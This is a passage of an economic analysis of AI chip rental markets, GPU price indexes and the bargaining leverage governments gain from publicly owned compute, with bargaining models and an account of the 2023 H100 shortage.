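# GPU shortages, rental prices and the bargaining value of government-owned computing power

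## How AI chips are rented and how governments come to hold them

Public compute is computing power for AI that a government owns, rents or subsidises and makes available to others, usually researchers and companies in its own country. Britain, India, China, the United States and the European Union all run such programmes. A government can attach conditions to access, such as safety testing or a share of the company's equity. How much it can ask for depends heavily on how easily the company could get the same chips elsewhere. AI chips were scarce in 2023, cheap to rent in 2024 and 2025, and scarce again for most of 2026, with signs of easing since November.

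### From the factory to the user

An AI model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and training or running it is essentially a matter of multiplying those tables. An accelerator, or GPU ("graphics processing unit", because the chips were first made for graphics), does many thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, is still the usual standard for comparison. "H100-class" below means the H100 and chips of similar power. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell.

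One chip is far too slow to train a large model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model, would therefore take a single H100 almost 8,000 years. In principle, 25,000 of them could finish in about four months, but only if they work as one machine. Each chip processes its own slice of the data, and often holds only a slice of the model. All the chips then pool their results, update the model and start the next step, repeating this cycle for months. If the links between them are slow, very expensive chips sit idle. This is why training clusters have fast connections inside each server (typically eight chips) and costly specialised networking between servers. For the same reason, 25,000 chips scattered over a hundred data centres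 are a poor substitute for a single cluster. Running a finished model for its users, known as inference, is easier to spread out, since one server or one rack can usually handle a request by itself.

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factory, so TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside them, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the servers. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, but they depend on outside factories and the same few memory makers. A bottleneck at any stage delays everything after it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) pointed to bottlenecks in both TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines and several kinds of memory. New factories take years to build, so a government in a hurry cannot simply pay to avoid these bottlenecks and has to wait like other buyers.

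Most finished servers go to hyperscalers and neoclouds, which rent them out. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. SemiAnalysis found that in many large deals, a hyperscaler rents a neocloud's whole cluster and passes the capacity on to an AI developer. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply, because its lender looks at the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue. Brokers also match smaller buyers and sellers, and tenants sublet. In December 2026, brokers were describing AI startups with surplus capacity to rent out, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A developer that turns down a government's chips therefore has more alternatives than those on the big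 clouds' price lists.

### Three ways to rent

Rental prices are quoted per GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some rentals, divides the market by length of commitment.

Short-term rental covers anything under three months. On-demand capacity is rented by the hour with no commitment, while "spot" or interruptible capacity costs less because the provider can take it back. Providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long stretches, so prices move in jumps. The share of capacity in use changes from day to day, and when all of it is in use, the posted price may look normal even though there is nothing to rent.

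Startups and smaller AI developers mostly rent on contracts of three months to about three years. Renters usually pay part of the bill up front, often around a quarter. SemiAnalysis treats the one-year contract as the most sensitive gauge of scarcity because the biggest developers rent on these terms whenever their own clusters lack capacity.

The four- and five-year deals are signed mainly by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A single deal can cover 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, which is roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, and the tenant often influences the cluster's design. The neocloud can use such a contract to secure a bank loan.

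Length of commitment makes an enormous difference to the price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what builders of AI data centres earn per megawatt:

| Commitment | Deal | Revenue per megawatt per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40m |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22m to $50m |
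| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | over $20m |
| 5 years or more | Nvidia's contract with IREN | $18.2m to $18.7m |
| 5 years or more | Nscale, average | $13.45m |
| 5 years or more | IREN's contract with Microsoft | $9.7m |

At the ratio of chips to megawatts given above, $40m works out at about $9.50 per GPU-hour and $9.7m at about $2.30. The conversion is rough, since the deals involve different chips and some of the figures count only the power that reaches the computers. The gap also reflects timing as well as contract length, since IREN signed with Microsoft in November 2025, when rents were near their lowest. Even so, the comparison shows that a price can easily mislead when it is quoted without the length of the contract. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure brings in $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors found that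 this matches the rate on contracts of a few months, and that the long contracts pay between a quarter and a little under half of it.

Cluster size and networking matter as much. A customer who wants one H100 for an afternoon is effectively in a different market from one who wants a thousand, wired together, for three months. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or slightly newer H200s and found that half the providers it asked were sold out. Small buyers had trouble too, because some of the large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) shows how much detail a usable quote needs. Each price in this Chinese series is labelled with the chip model, its memory, the type of machine, the region and the billing tier.

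### Why four indexes give four prices

Several firms now publish a daily or hourly "market price" for each major chip. Around 1 December 2026, the B200 prices from Ornn, S&P Global's Platts, Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis ranged from roughly $6.62 to $8.92 per GPU-hour, with the highest about a third above the lowest. Each of these four firms measures something different.

Ornn bases its price index only on completed rentals. The exchange operator ICE, which announced plans in May 2026 for futures contracts on Ornn's prices, calls it the first compute index based solely on transactions. Nobody can move such an index by posting an unrealistic price, but it also doesn't count buyers who find nothing to rent.

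Platts, best known for its oil prices, started its GPU price series on 1 December. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) describes sixteen daily assessments covering four Nvidia chips. Each chip has an on-demand and an interruptible price, and each price is given both per GPU-hour and per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces). All four chips are the SXM version, which is made for densely linked servers. The series excludes long contracts.

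Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million price points from rental platforms around the world, and it adjusts these prices to a standard configuration. The index menu on its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists neocloud and hyperscaler versions for the H100 and a single daily figure for the B200.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted average of prices across hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with hyperscalers weighted most heavily. For the H100, the firm blends in its own survey of contract prices. It has no such survey for the B200, so that index uses prices collected automatically from providers.

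These choices can affect an index more than the state of the market does. In the history that SemiAnalysis publishes for the H100, the composite index was $2.84 in October 2025, when typical one-year contracts cost $1.45 to $1.95. By March 2026 on-demand capacity had sold out and one-year contracts cost $2.00 to $2.70, but the composite was $2.80. An official who watched only the composite would have missed the start of the 2026 shortage. The composite probably stayed flat because it gives heavy weight to hyperscalers' posted prices, which rarely change.

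CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (draft, July 2026) describes an index that excludes hyperscalers, which SemiAnalysis includes. It averages on-demand quotes from about fifteen smaller providers and caps each provider's weight at 25%. If one marketplace supplied 60 of 100 quotes, its share would fall from 60% to 25%, and the other 40 quotes would each count 1.875 times to make up the remaining 75%. Before averaging, the method removes any provider whose average price has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted figure or is more than 60% away from the median provider's. If fewer than five providers remain, the index keeps its previous value.

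Those filters are a reasonable guard against typing errors and manipulation, but in a real shortage they would probably make the index understate the rise in prices. The first provider to raise its price by 40% would drop out of the average until its price was within 30% of the median again. If most providers sold out and withdrew their listings, the index would freeze.

Advertised and actual prices can also differ for the same chip in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed neocloud rentals, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median advertised on-demand rate of $3.53. The two figures come from different samples and slightly different days, so the 79-cent gap doesn't cleanly measure how much sellers discount. It is still a reason for caution when a ministry claims to offer chips at some percentage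 below "the market price", because the size of the discount depends on which market price the ministry uses. In bargaining, the relevant price is what the particular developer would pay for a cluster of the size and duration it needs, and for large rentals that price is usually private.

### How governments come to hold chips

The most direct way for a government to get AI chips is to buy them. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with about 5,400 H100-class accelerators. A single long-term deal of the kind described above gives a frontier developer more than four times as many chips, and newer ones. An owner decides who can use its machines and for how long, and rising rents do not affect the machines it already has. But it has to choose the hardware years ahead and keep it as it ages. A government can get similar control for a limited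 time by signing a long rental contract.

Under India's IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies supply the chips and the government pays part of the hourly fee for approved users. This is quicker to set up than a government supercomputer, but the companies still own the chips, and the programme depends on their willingness to keep renting them out at the agreed rate when other customers offer more.

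Several Chinese cities issue computing vouchers, which are a step further from government ownership. The recipient gets a sum to spend on computing and finds a provider that will accept it. A voucher for a fixed sum buys half as many hours when rents double, and none when no provider has capacity to sell.

Governments also get computing power through donated cloud credits. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, combines government supercomputers with credits and other access from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The government chooses which researchers receive the donated access, but can hand out only as much as the donors decide to give. Some donors also build AI models, so the government would find it awkward to use their gifts to put pressure on developers.

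All four routes count as public compute, and programmes rarely break down their headline chip counts by route. The distinction matters for bargaining because only a government with a firm claim on particular machines can promise capacity in a month when the market has none.

### What governments can ask for

The most common conditions restrict who may apply and for what purpose. A programme may admit only domestic companies, only universities, or only projects in health or in a national language. Other conditions require the developer to publish a paper, release the data it used, or release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

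Safety conditions could include testing before release, access for government evaluators, protection of the weights against theft, and prompt reporting of serious incidents. Financial conditions include equity, royalties, or cheap access to the finished model for public services. A government may also want the company to stay in the country, keep its data there, or give public bodies priority in an emergency.

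These demands vary widely in what they cost the developer, so a long list of them does not prove bargaining power. The measure used here, compute leverage, is the cost of the conditions a developer would accept in return for public compute, beyond what it would do anyway. It therefore excludes a startup's promise to release its next model if the startup has always released its models. An academic lab's agreement to publish its results also adds almost nothing, whereas the figure rises a lot if a company delays a profitable product by two months so that government evaluators can test it.

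The developer's outside option, meaning the best it can do if it refuses the government's offer, limits what the government can demand. The developer may be able to rent the same chips from a neocloud the next week, in which case refusing costs it little besides money. In a sold-out market, its best alternative may be a six-month wait, a smaller model on older chips, a sublet from a rival with spare servers, or an offer from another government with fewer conditions.

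## What a government can ask for when chips are dear, cheap or unavailable

Suppose a government offers a developer H GPU-hours at s dollars an hour, on condition that the developer does something costly, such as delaying a release while outside experts test it. If similar chips rent for p dollars an hour elsewhere, accepting the offer saves the developer H × (p − s) in rent. A developer that can rent freely will accept any condition that costs it less than this saving.

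When the market has sold out, refusing also means waiting. Let W stand for what it is worth to the developer to have the capacity now instead of when the market can next supply it. This is the rationing premium for the whole quantity. The costliest condition the developer will accept is then:

C = H × (p − s) + W

A million free GPU-hours save a developer $2 million if the rent elsewhere is $2 an hour. If a neocloud has the chips ready next week, the developer will accept government conditions that cost it up to that amount. If the nearest available cluster is four months away, and each month of delay would cost the developer $500,000 in profit, W adds another $2 million and the developer will accept conditions that cost it up to $4 million. The government could then charge the full $2 an hour and still ask for conditions that cost the developer up to W.

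W is zero whenever the developer can promptly get what it needs at the going price, however high that price is. Chips can therefore be expensive without being unavailable, although the two often occur together. Both were true in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s on Amazon's cloud. Amazon can take these chips back, so customers willing to pay that much were presumably trying to avoid a wait.

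Nobody publishes a figure for W, and it varies enormously between developers. For a university group whose paper can wait until the autumn, W is close to zero. The saving on rent can also overstate what a gift of computing time is worth to the recipient. A startup that would have bought one million GPU-hours does not value a gift of ten million at their full market price. If it may not resell them, the extra nine million are worth only what it can do with them.

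### Why the government usually gets less

At C the developer is indifferent between the offer and its best alternative, so it has no reason to volunteer that much. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) offers a way to work out where below C the two sides settle. Nash measures each side's gain against what it would get without a deal, and makes three assumptions: the two sides never settle for a deal when another would be better for both, removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome, and neither side is the more skilled bargainer. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains satisfies all three. If both sides count their gains in money, each makes the same profit.

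Suppose the ceiling is $18 million, the chips would otherwise stand idle, and the condition is a transfer of shares. Nash's solution then gives the government $9 million of shares, half the ceiling. If the government could instead rent the chips to someone else for $18 million, it would need $18 million of shares just to break even, leaving no gain to divide. In that case, a W of $10 million would raise the ceiling to $28 million, and the government would get $23 million of shares. A safety condition can create a gain even without W, because a test may be worth far more to the public than it costs the company.

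Nash also assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. That is unlikely to hold here, because only the developer knows how long it can wait, and it gets a better deal if officials think it is patient.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, reached Nash's result in a different way, using a model in which two sides take turns making offers. In one version, the bargainers want to settle because delay makes a deal worth less to them. In the other, they want to settle because the talks might break down. As these pressures become negligible, the outcome in both versions approaches Nash's solution, but only if the modeller chooses the right disagreement point.

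For public compute, that choice depends on what the developer can do during the talks. If it can run its work on on-demand chips while it negotiates, it can tolerate long talks, which strengthens its position. Signing a year-long contract with a neocloud, however, would end the talks. In this kind of model, an option like that sets a minimum on what the developer will accept and otherwise has no effect.

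Suppose a project on idle public chips would earn the developer $30 million before the cost of any conditions. An even split gives each side $15 million. If the developer could rent chips elsewhere for $20 million, it would keep only $10 million by leaving, so the split stays at $15 million each. The government gets less than its $20 million ceiling. If chips rent for $10 million, the developer can keep $20 million by leaving, so the government must offer it at least that much. That leaves the government with $10 million, which is now its ceiling. A rise in rent from $10 million to $15 million therefore increases the government's share, but a further rise does not.

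*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the prediction that an outside option matters only when a bargainer would really leave to take it. This prediction performed better than the older approach, which treats the outside option as the starting point for dividing the gains. That is some reason to doubt that every increase in GPU rental prices strengthens a ministry's bargaining position, although bargaining in an experiment is very different from negotiating a supercomputer contract.

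Impatience also affects the split. In the version with costly delay, a developer that discounts the future three times as heavily as the government gets a quarter of the gains instead of half. A sold-out market can therefore help the government in two ways, by adding W to the ceiling and by making the developer more impatient. But the government can be impatient too, since officials may have a launch date to meet and idle machines lose value every month.

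Many public programmes publish their terms and invite applications instead of negotiating. A government that can credibly refuse to negotiate might get the whole of C from a single applicant. But if everyone faces the same terms, those terms have to be acceptable to the least eager applicant the programme wants to attract, so more desperate applicants give up less than they would have been willing to.

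### A 90-day offer at three prices

Consider 5,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, which is most of Isambard-AI for a season. That makes 5,000 × 90 × 24, or 10.8 million GPU-hours. If the government charges nothing and W is zero, C is simply 10.8 million times the market rent. SemiAnalysis gives the price of one-year H100 contracts as a range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the deals in its survey:

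| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Midpoint | C at the midpoint | C using the composite index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65 to $3.30 | $2.98 | $32m | $71m |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 | $1.70 | $18m | $31m |
| March 2026 | $2.00 to $2.70 | $2.35 | $25m | $30m |

The columns differ widely, most of all in 2023, when the composite index is more than twice the contract price. The contract prices are the better guide because a developer that wants thousands of chips rents on contract, but they probably still understate the cost of a 90-day rental. On-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in October 2025, which would put the offer at about $28 million if a provider had 5,000 of them to rent together.

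Charging a fee makes C more sensitive to market rents. At $1 an hour, the offer would have been worth $7.6 million in October 2025 and $14.6 million in March 2026, so a 38% rise in rents would almost have doubled the government's ceiling. At $1.80 an hour, it would have been worth nothing in October, because a typical private contract was cheaper. A subsidy that covers a fixed share of the bill does not add this sensitivity. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a programme in Shenzhen that pays up to 50% of compute costs. At 50%, C is half the figure for free access, whatever the market rent.

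What a government can get in return for $25 million of computing power depends on the recipient. In March 2026, a startup valued at $250 million could have given up a tenth of its shares and broken even, provided that it would otherwise have spent $25 million on chips. A company of that size might have budgeted for only two million GPU-hours, or $4.7 million, in which case it would give up much less equity. It might still agree to terms that change how it does business.

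Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. That is about $185 million a day, so the offer is worth a little over three hours of sales. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1%, a two-month delay for testing would cost roughly $110 million in sales, more than four times the rent the company would save. The lost profit would be smaller, but a government would still struggle to get such a delay in exchange for 5,000 chips.

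W could change this, at least for smaller companies. For a startup facing a five-month wait in March 2026, W would equal the $25 million in saved rent if each month of delay cost it $5 million. That monthly loss would be high for a company still developing its first product, but plausible for one that has paying customers and no chips to serve them.

### Compute compared with cash

A government that gives away GPU-hours gives up the rent it could have charged for them. In October 2025 the 90-day offer was worth $18 million to a developer that would otherwise have rented the chips, and it cost the public the same amount in lost rent. In March 2026 both figures were $25 million. If the government had instead rented its cluster to someone else and given the developer the $25 million in cash on the same condition, the developer would have had the same reason to accept.

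In general, the cost of the conditions that a government can get for each dollar it gives up is:

C ÷ [H × (p − s)] = 1 + W ÷ [H × (p − s)]

When W is zero, the answer is 1 whether chips rent for $1 or $10, so high rents alone give compute no advantage over cash. If W had been $10 million in March 2026, the answer would have been about 1.4. Rationing does give compute an advantage, because money cannot quickly buy a cluster when none is available to rent.

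Welfare economists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether to give poor households food and housing or the money to buy them. *The Form of Transfers* (2024) sets out the textbook answer. Recipients are as well off with the goods as with cash of equal value, unless they have to take more than they would have bought. A startup given ten times the computing time it wanted would have been better off with cash, so for that startup the ratio above is less than 1.

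The comparison with cash depends on what the government could earn by renting out its chips. If a public body may not rent them out commercially and they would otherwise sit idle, giving away time on them costs it little more than the electricity. Compute then looks very cheap, but only because of the rule against renting. In a shortage, if the government can auction its GPU-hours to the most desperate bidder, the rent it gives up includes that bidder's W, and the advantage over cash disappears. In practice, a government has this advantage if it values its chips at the contract price and would not have auctioned them.

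When rents rise, a ministry that already owns chips has more valuable computing time to offer without asking the treasury for more money, while a fixed cash budget buys fewer hours. The government could equally have spent this investment gain on something else, but the gain still explains why a ministry might feel more powerful. If rents fall, the same chips are worth less.

Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, reviewed reasons why governments nevertheless give goods. Some carry over to chips:

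- An offer of GPU-hours puts off applicants who have no use for them, whereas a cash grant attracts anyone who can write a convincing proposal. This saves officials some screening, but does not make a developer accept harsher conditions.
- Many startups cannot borrow. A one-year contract for 5,000 H100s at March 2026 prices comes to about $103 million, of which a typical provider would want about a quarter up front. Free public chips solve that problem, but a large enough grant would too.
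- Goods and cash also affect prices differently. If a government hands out cash while the number of chips is fixed, developers bid against each other and chip owners collect much of the money. Lending out chips avoids this, although a government that bought them during the shortage has already pushed up the price for everyone else.

The same survey discusses paternalism, the wish to influence what recipients do with the help. Conditions exist for that purpose, but a government can attach them to cash as well. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), whose title refers to the "notice of funding opportunity" that announces a US federal grant, found that American agencies rarely attach conditions about AI to their grants. The few that set AI-specific terms before awarding a grant mostly ask for broad disclosure, discourage the use of AI or ban it. Agencies that don't use the bargaining power of their grants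 would not necessarily do better with chips.

Compute has a practical advantage over a grant in enforcing conditions, because the operator delivers it hour by hour and can stop at any time, whereas a grant is hard to recover once the developer has spent it. A government could get much of the same effect by paying the grant in monthly instalments. Either way, the threat weakens as less support remains to be withheld. In March 2026, cutting off the example cluster with 30 of the 90 days left would have cost the developer about $8.5 million in rent, and the developer would also have faced disruption and any wait for a replacement. After day 90 there would have been no compute left to cut off, so a promise to report incidents for years after release needs a contract that a court will enforce.

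### Owning some chips and controlling all of them

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute as a policy lever. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can exclude people from using them, and their chips can be counted. A handful of companies also dominate the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues argue that these facts let governments see who is developing powerful AI, steer computing power towards useful projects and deny it to those who break the rules.

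Much of that power comes from controlling everyone's access to chips, which is very different from owning 5,000 of them. In one of the paper's examples, a "compute reserve", a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market value, then sell or rent them out at a pace it thought safe. In one version, the reserve would review the risks every six months and might fill only half of each order. A developer that refused its terms would have nowhere else to get the chips. In the formula, p would no longer be a price the developer could pay, and the ceiling would approach the full value of whatever the developer wanted to build.

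Sastry and colleagues offer the reserve as an illustration and acknowledge that it would be hugely expensive, would probably raise chip prices and would give a few officials a great deal of power. They also note in a footnote that many economists prefer cash to transfers in kind.

In February 2024, the paper reported that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large chip orders. A year later, one-year H100 contracts were about 30% cheaper, so developers would have been much less interested in chips that a government offered to lend. A government with legal power over the supply chain could still have denied chips to a developer, because the supply chain was still concentrated.

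*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to make access to the newest chips conditional on joining a system of oversight, citing their scarcity as part of the reason. A law forbidding anyone to supply developers that stay out would work even when chips are plentiful, but the threat of losing a place in a government queue works only while chips are scarce enough that developers have to wait for them.

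When buyers have to queue for chips, a government might make a cheaper kind of offer by giving a developer an earlier place. The Defense Production Act, which Sastry and colleagues mention as a way to stock a reserve, lets the US government order standard products and require the supplier to fill its order first. If a government could pass its place in the queue to a developer, the developer would pay the full price and the government would lose no rent, so C would equal W. The buyers pushed back in the queue would wait longer and would certainly object, and it is unclear whether the act could lawfully be used this way.

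Several later papers question how long control over compute will matter:

- *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which returns to scale diminish and the advantage of very large AI models over cheap ones shrinks. Restricting total compute might then fail to keep powerful AI out of anyone's hands.
- *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that better algorithms may let developers get around limits on hardware, and found that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the search for such algorithms.
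- *The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research, but objects to the further step of using it as a proxy for the risk that someone will turn AI into a weapon.

These are mainly objections to denying people compute. A government offering chips only needs developers to want them now, and in 2026 they plainly did. Better algorithms could lower W, because a developer that can make do with fewer chips loses less by waiting. But if they let each chip do more valuable work, developers will pay more for it. The 2026 shortage suggests that this second effect has been stronger so far, since SemiAnalysis traced much of the shortage to coding tools and other AI agents that had become worth several times their cost. If the cheap models do catch up, as *Meek Models* predicts, public chips would lose bargaining value even if they stayed scarce.

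*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies, as well as states, gain power from being able to shut people out of a cluster easily. A hyperscaler can also attach conditions to the use of its chips, or waive those conditions to win a customer from a public programme.

### Cheap conditions, lock-in and ageing chips

Some conditions require the developer to change almost nothing. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes two openly developed language models that relied on public machines. BigScience's model used compute donated by the French government, and Apertus relied on the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The paper recommends requiring publicly funded AI projects to release their code, data and models under permissive licences. Such a rule would be little burden to these two projects, which already aimed to be open, but a company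 that sells access to a closed model could lose most of its business.

A fixed requirement of open release therefore tends to attract developers who would have released their models anyway. The public may still get good value, because the project might not have happened without the chips, but the government has chosen whom to help without changing anyone's release plans. Some safety conditions also cost developers little. Giving government evaluators a week with a finished model before its planned release might take a few engineers' time, and $18 million of free compute would easily make up for that, even in the slack market of October 2025.

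A government may be able to ask for more over time as a developer comes to depend on its cluster. After a year, the developer has stored its data there and tuned its software to the machines. If moving would cost it $3 million, the government can ask for up to $3 million more at renewal. A sensible developer will anticipate this and either demand better terms at the start or keep a second supplier. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) recommends that public programmes make work portable, provide access to more than one operator and agree exit terms in advance. These measures would weaken the government's bargaining power over its users, but they would also protect the government where it depends on a cloud company for chips.

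A cluster usually loses value as it ages, but not steadily. According to SemiAnalysis, the midpoint price of one-year H100 contracts fell 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, then rose 38% in five months. In early 2026, some customers were renewing H100s at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed contracts running until 2028.

Holding chips back in October 2025 to offer them in March 2026 would have been an expensive way for a government to gain bargaining power. Leaving 5,000 H100s idle for those five months would have cost about $31 million in rent at October prices, minus the electricity saved, while the rise in rents added only $7 million to the value of the 90-day offer. W would have had to be above $20 million to make up the difference. By renting the chips out on short terms, with a right to take them back at a month's notice, the government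 would have kept most of the income and still had chips to offer when the market sold out.

Finally, the cluster may be too small for the developer's purpose. At the speeds given earlier, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Reaching the threshold would take about 19 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date. A frontier developer could still use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, but it would compare them with other clusters of that size. W would then be the cost of waiting for a few thousand more chips, which is much smaller than the cost of delaying its next big training run.

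## 2023 to early 2024: the H100 shortage and the governments that joined the queue

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the big cloud companies began to offer Nvidia's H100 in March 2023. By August, a developer that wanted a few thousand H100s had to wait several months for them. A government with that many to spare would have been in a strong bargaining position, but neither Britain nor the United States had them. Britain ordered a supercomputer that autumn. The following January, the US government launched a pilot programme that relied on technology companies to donate much of its computing power.

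### Why there were too few H100s

*Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), the most detailed account from the time, draws on conversations with cloud company executives, startup founders and engineers, most of them anonymous. TSMC could apparently make enough of the processors. A retired chip-industry professional told Pascal that the bottleneck was the next step, a packaging method called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin slab of silicon, with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. Without those connections, the processor would be idle most of the time because data would reach it too slowly.

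The high-bandwidth memory that the H100 needs was scarce too. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, and one researcher described it to Pascal as a nightmare to produce. SK Hynix supplied most or all of the H100's memory. Samsung and Micron had not yet managed to expand their production.

Pascal's sources thought that an H100 took about six months from the start of production to sale, and that TSMC's large customers reserved factory capacity perhaps a year ahead. Nvidia and TSMC had therefore largely planned the summer 2023 supply of H100s before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

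Meanwhile, demand had jumped. The H100 trained models a little over twice as fast as its predecessor, the A100, and ran them about three and a half times as fast. Startups that hoped to compete with OpenAI wanted thousands. Pascal estimated that the main buyers might want about 432,000 H100s in total, worth roughly $15 billion.

That total became the best-known number of the shortage, but it is a sum of guesses: 50,000 for OpenAI, 22,000 for Inflection (then a well-funded rival), 120,000 for four big clouds, 100,000 for the smaller clouds, and 10,000 each for four other developers. These add up to 332,000, so the total is right only if Meta wanted another 100,000. Pascal first put Meta at 25,000 and then mentioned hearing the higher figure. Pascal also acknowledged some double counting, because several of the developers rented their chips from clouds on the same list. The total drops to 245,000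 with the lower figure for Meta and without the six developers that might have rented.

Even that many chips would have cost $8.6 billion at Pascal's price of about $35,000 each, twice what Nvidia's whole data-centre business took in between February and April 2023. The estimate also left out Chinese companies, which were buying a version of the chip made for export.

Some companies ordered chips before they needed them because they feared there would be none later, which lengthened the queue and gave others reason to do the same. This precautionary demand can disappear quickly once chips are easy to get. Pascal expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2023 and perhaps into 2024, which was about right.

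### What an H100 cost, and who got one

Cheah's *$2 H100s* describes the market from the point of view of a founder whose company rents chips to run other people's models. H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour. The price then rose above $8, and H100s were hard to find. At the start of 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85.

Contract prices varied much less. SemiAnalysis puts one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and slightly lower in the second half, when the queues were longest. Customers paid around $3 if they could wait for a cluster and commit to a year, but might have paid $8 if they needed chips that week.

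The gap of about $5 an hour is the nearest thing to a public figure for the rationing premium in 2023. Part of it is unrelated to scarcity, since hourly rental always costs more than a long commitment. In October 2025, when chips were plentiful, the difference was about 90 cents. Subtracting that leaves roughly $4 an hour that some customers were willing to pay to avoid a wait. They were probably the most desperate customers and rented small quantities, so $4 multiplied by the size of a supercomputer isn't a sound measure of a government's bargaining power.

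Contract prices stayed flat partly because Nvidia did not raise its own prices enough to eliminate the queue. Pascal found that Nvidia raised them to some extent, but that who got H100s ultimately depended on whom Nvidia preferred.

Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation. If Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for its cloud in general, they counted against that allocation, but if it asked on behalf of a particular startup that Nvidia was keen on, Nvidia might supply them on top of the allocation. Nvidia therefore wanted to know who the final user would be, and it favoured famous names and startups with impressive founders. A large order with a lot of money up front also helped.

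The results were unusual for the cloud business. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, while Google's cloud had about 25,000. Several people suspected that Nvidia allocated fewer GPUs to clouds that were designing competing chips, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pascal called this speculation, though it fits these figures.

By August 2023 Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out of H100s for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands, and Amazon's nearly had. A startup that ordered 5,000 could expect 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest after about six. The wait was mainly for the eight-chip servers used in training clusters, while four-chip servers were fairly easy to get.

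Most startups gave up on their usual cloud and rented from whichever company had supply. Many signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million. Cheah reports that providers pushed for commitments of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, with half to all of the money paid up front, and that startups agreed to be first in line for a new cluster. At $4 an hour, 1,000 H100s for three years would have cost about $105 million, with at least $53 million due up front.

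Cheah's $4 is well above the contract prices that SemiAnalysis recorded. Both figures could be right if startups were paying extra for an early place in the queue, because SemiAnalysis reports only the middle half of the deals in its survey and so understates what the most impatient customers paid. Some of these startups later abandoned their plans to train models, which left them with years of prepaid capacity to sublet.

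Others gave up shares. Pascal mentions unusual deals in which a big cloud offered a startup a good price in exchange for equity, so a government that asked for equity in 2023 would have been copying a commercial practice. A few companies considered AMD's chips, but they would have had to adapt software written for Nvidia's. One cloud executive guessed this would take at least two months, while an engineer thought the delay would be trivial. The question remained open for a company about to spend $300 million on 10,000 chips.

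A startup willing to pay half of a three-year bill in advance would probably also have let government evaluators test its model in return for chips it could use at once. Larger companies were short of chips too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the shortage was delaying several of the company's features, including models that could read longer documents and handle images. These developers might have accepted quite demanding conditions from a government that had several thousand H100s running in the autumn of 2023.

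### Britain orders a supercomputer

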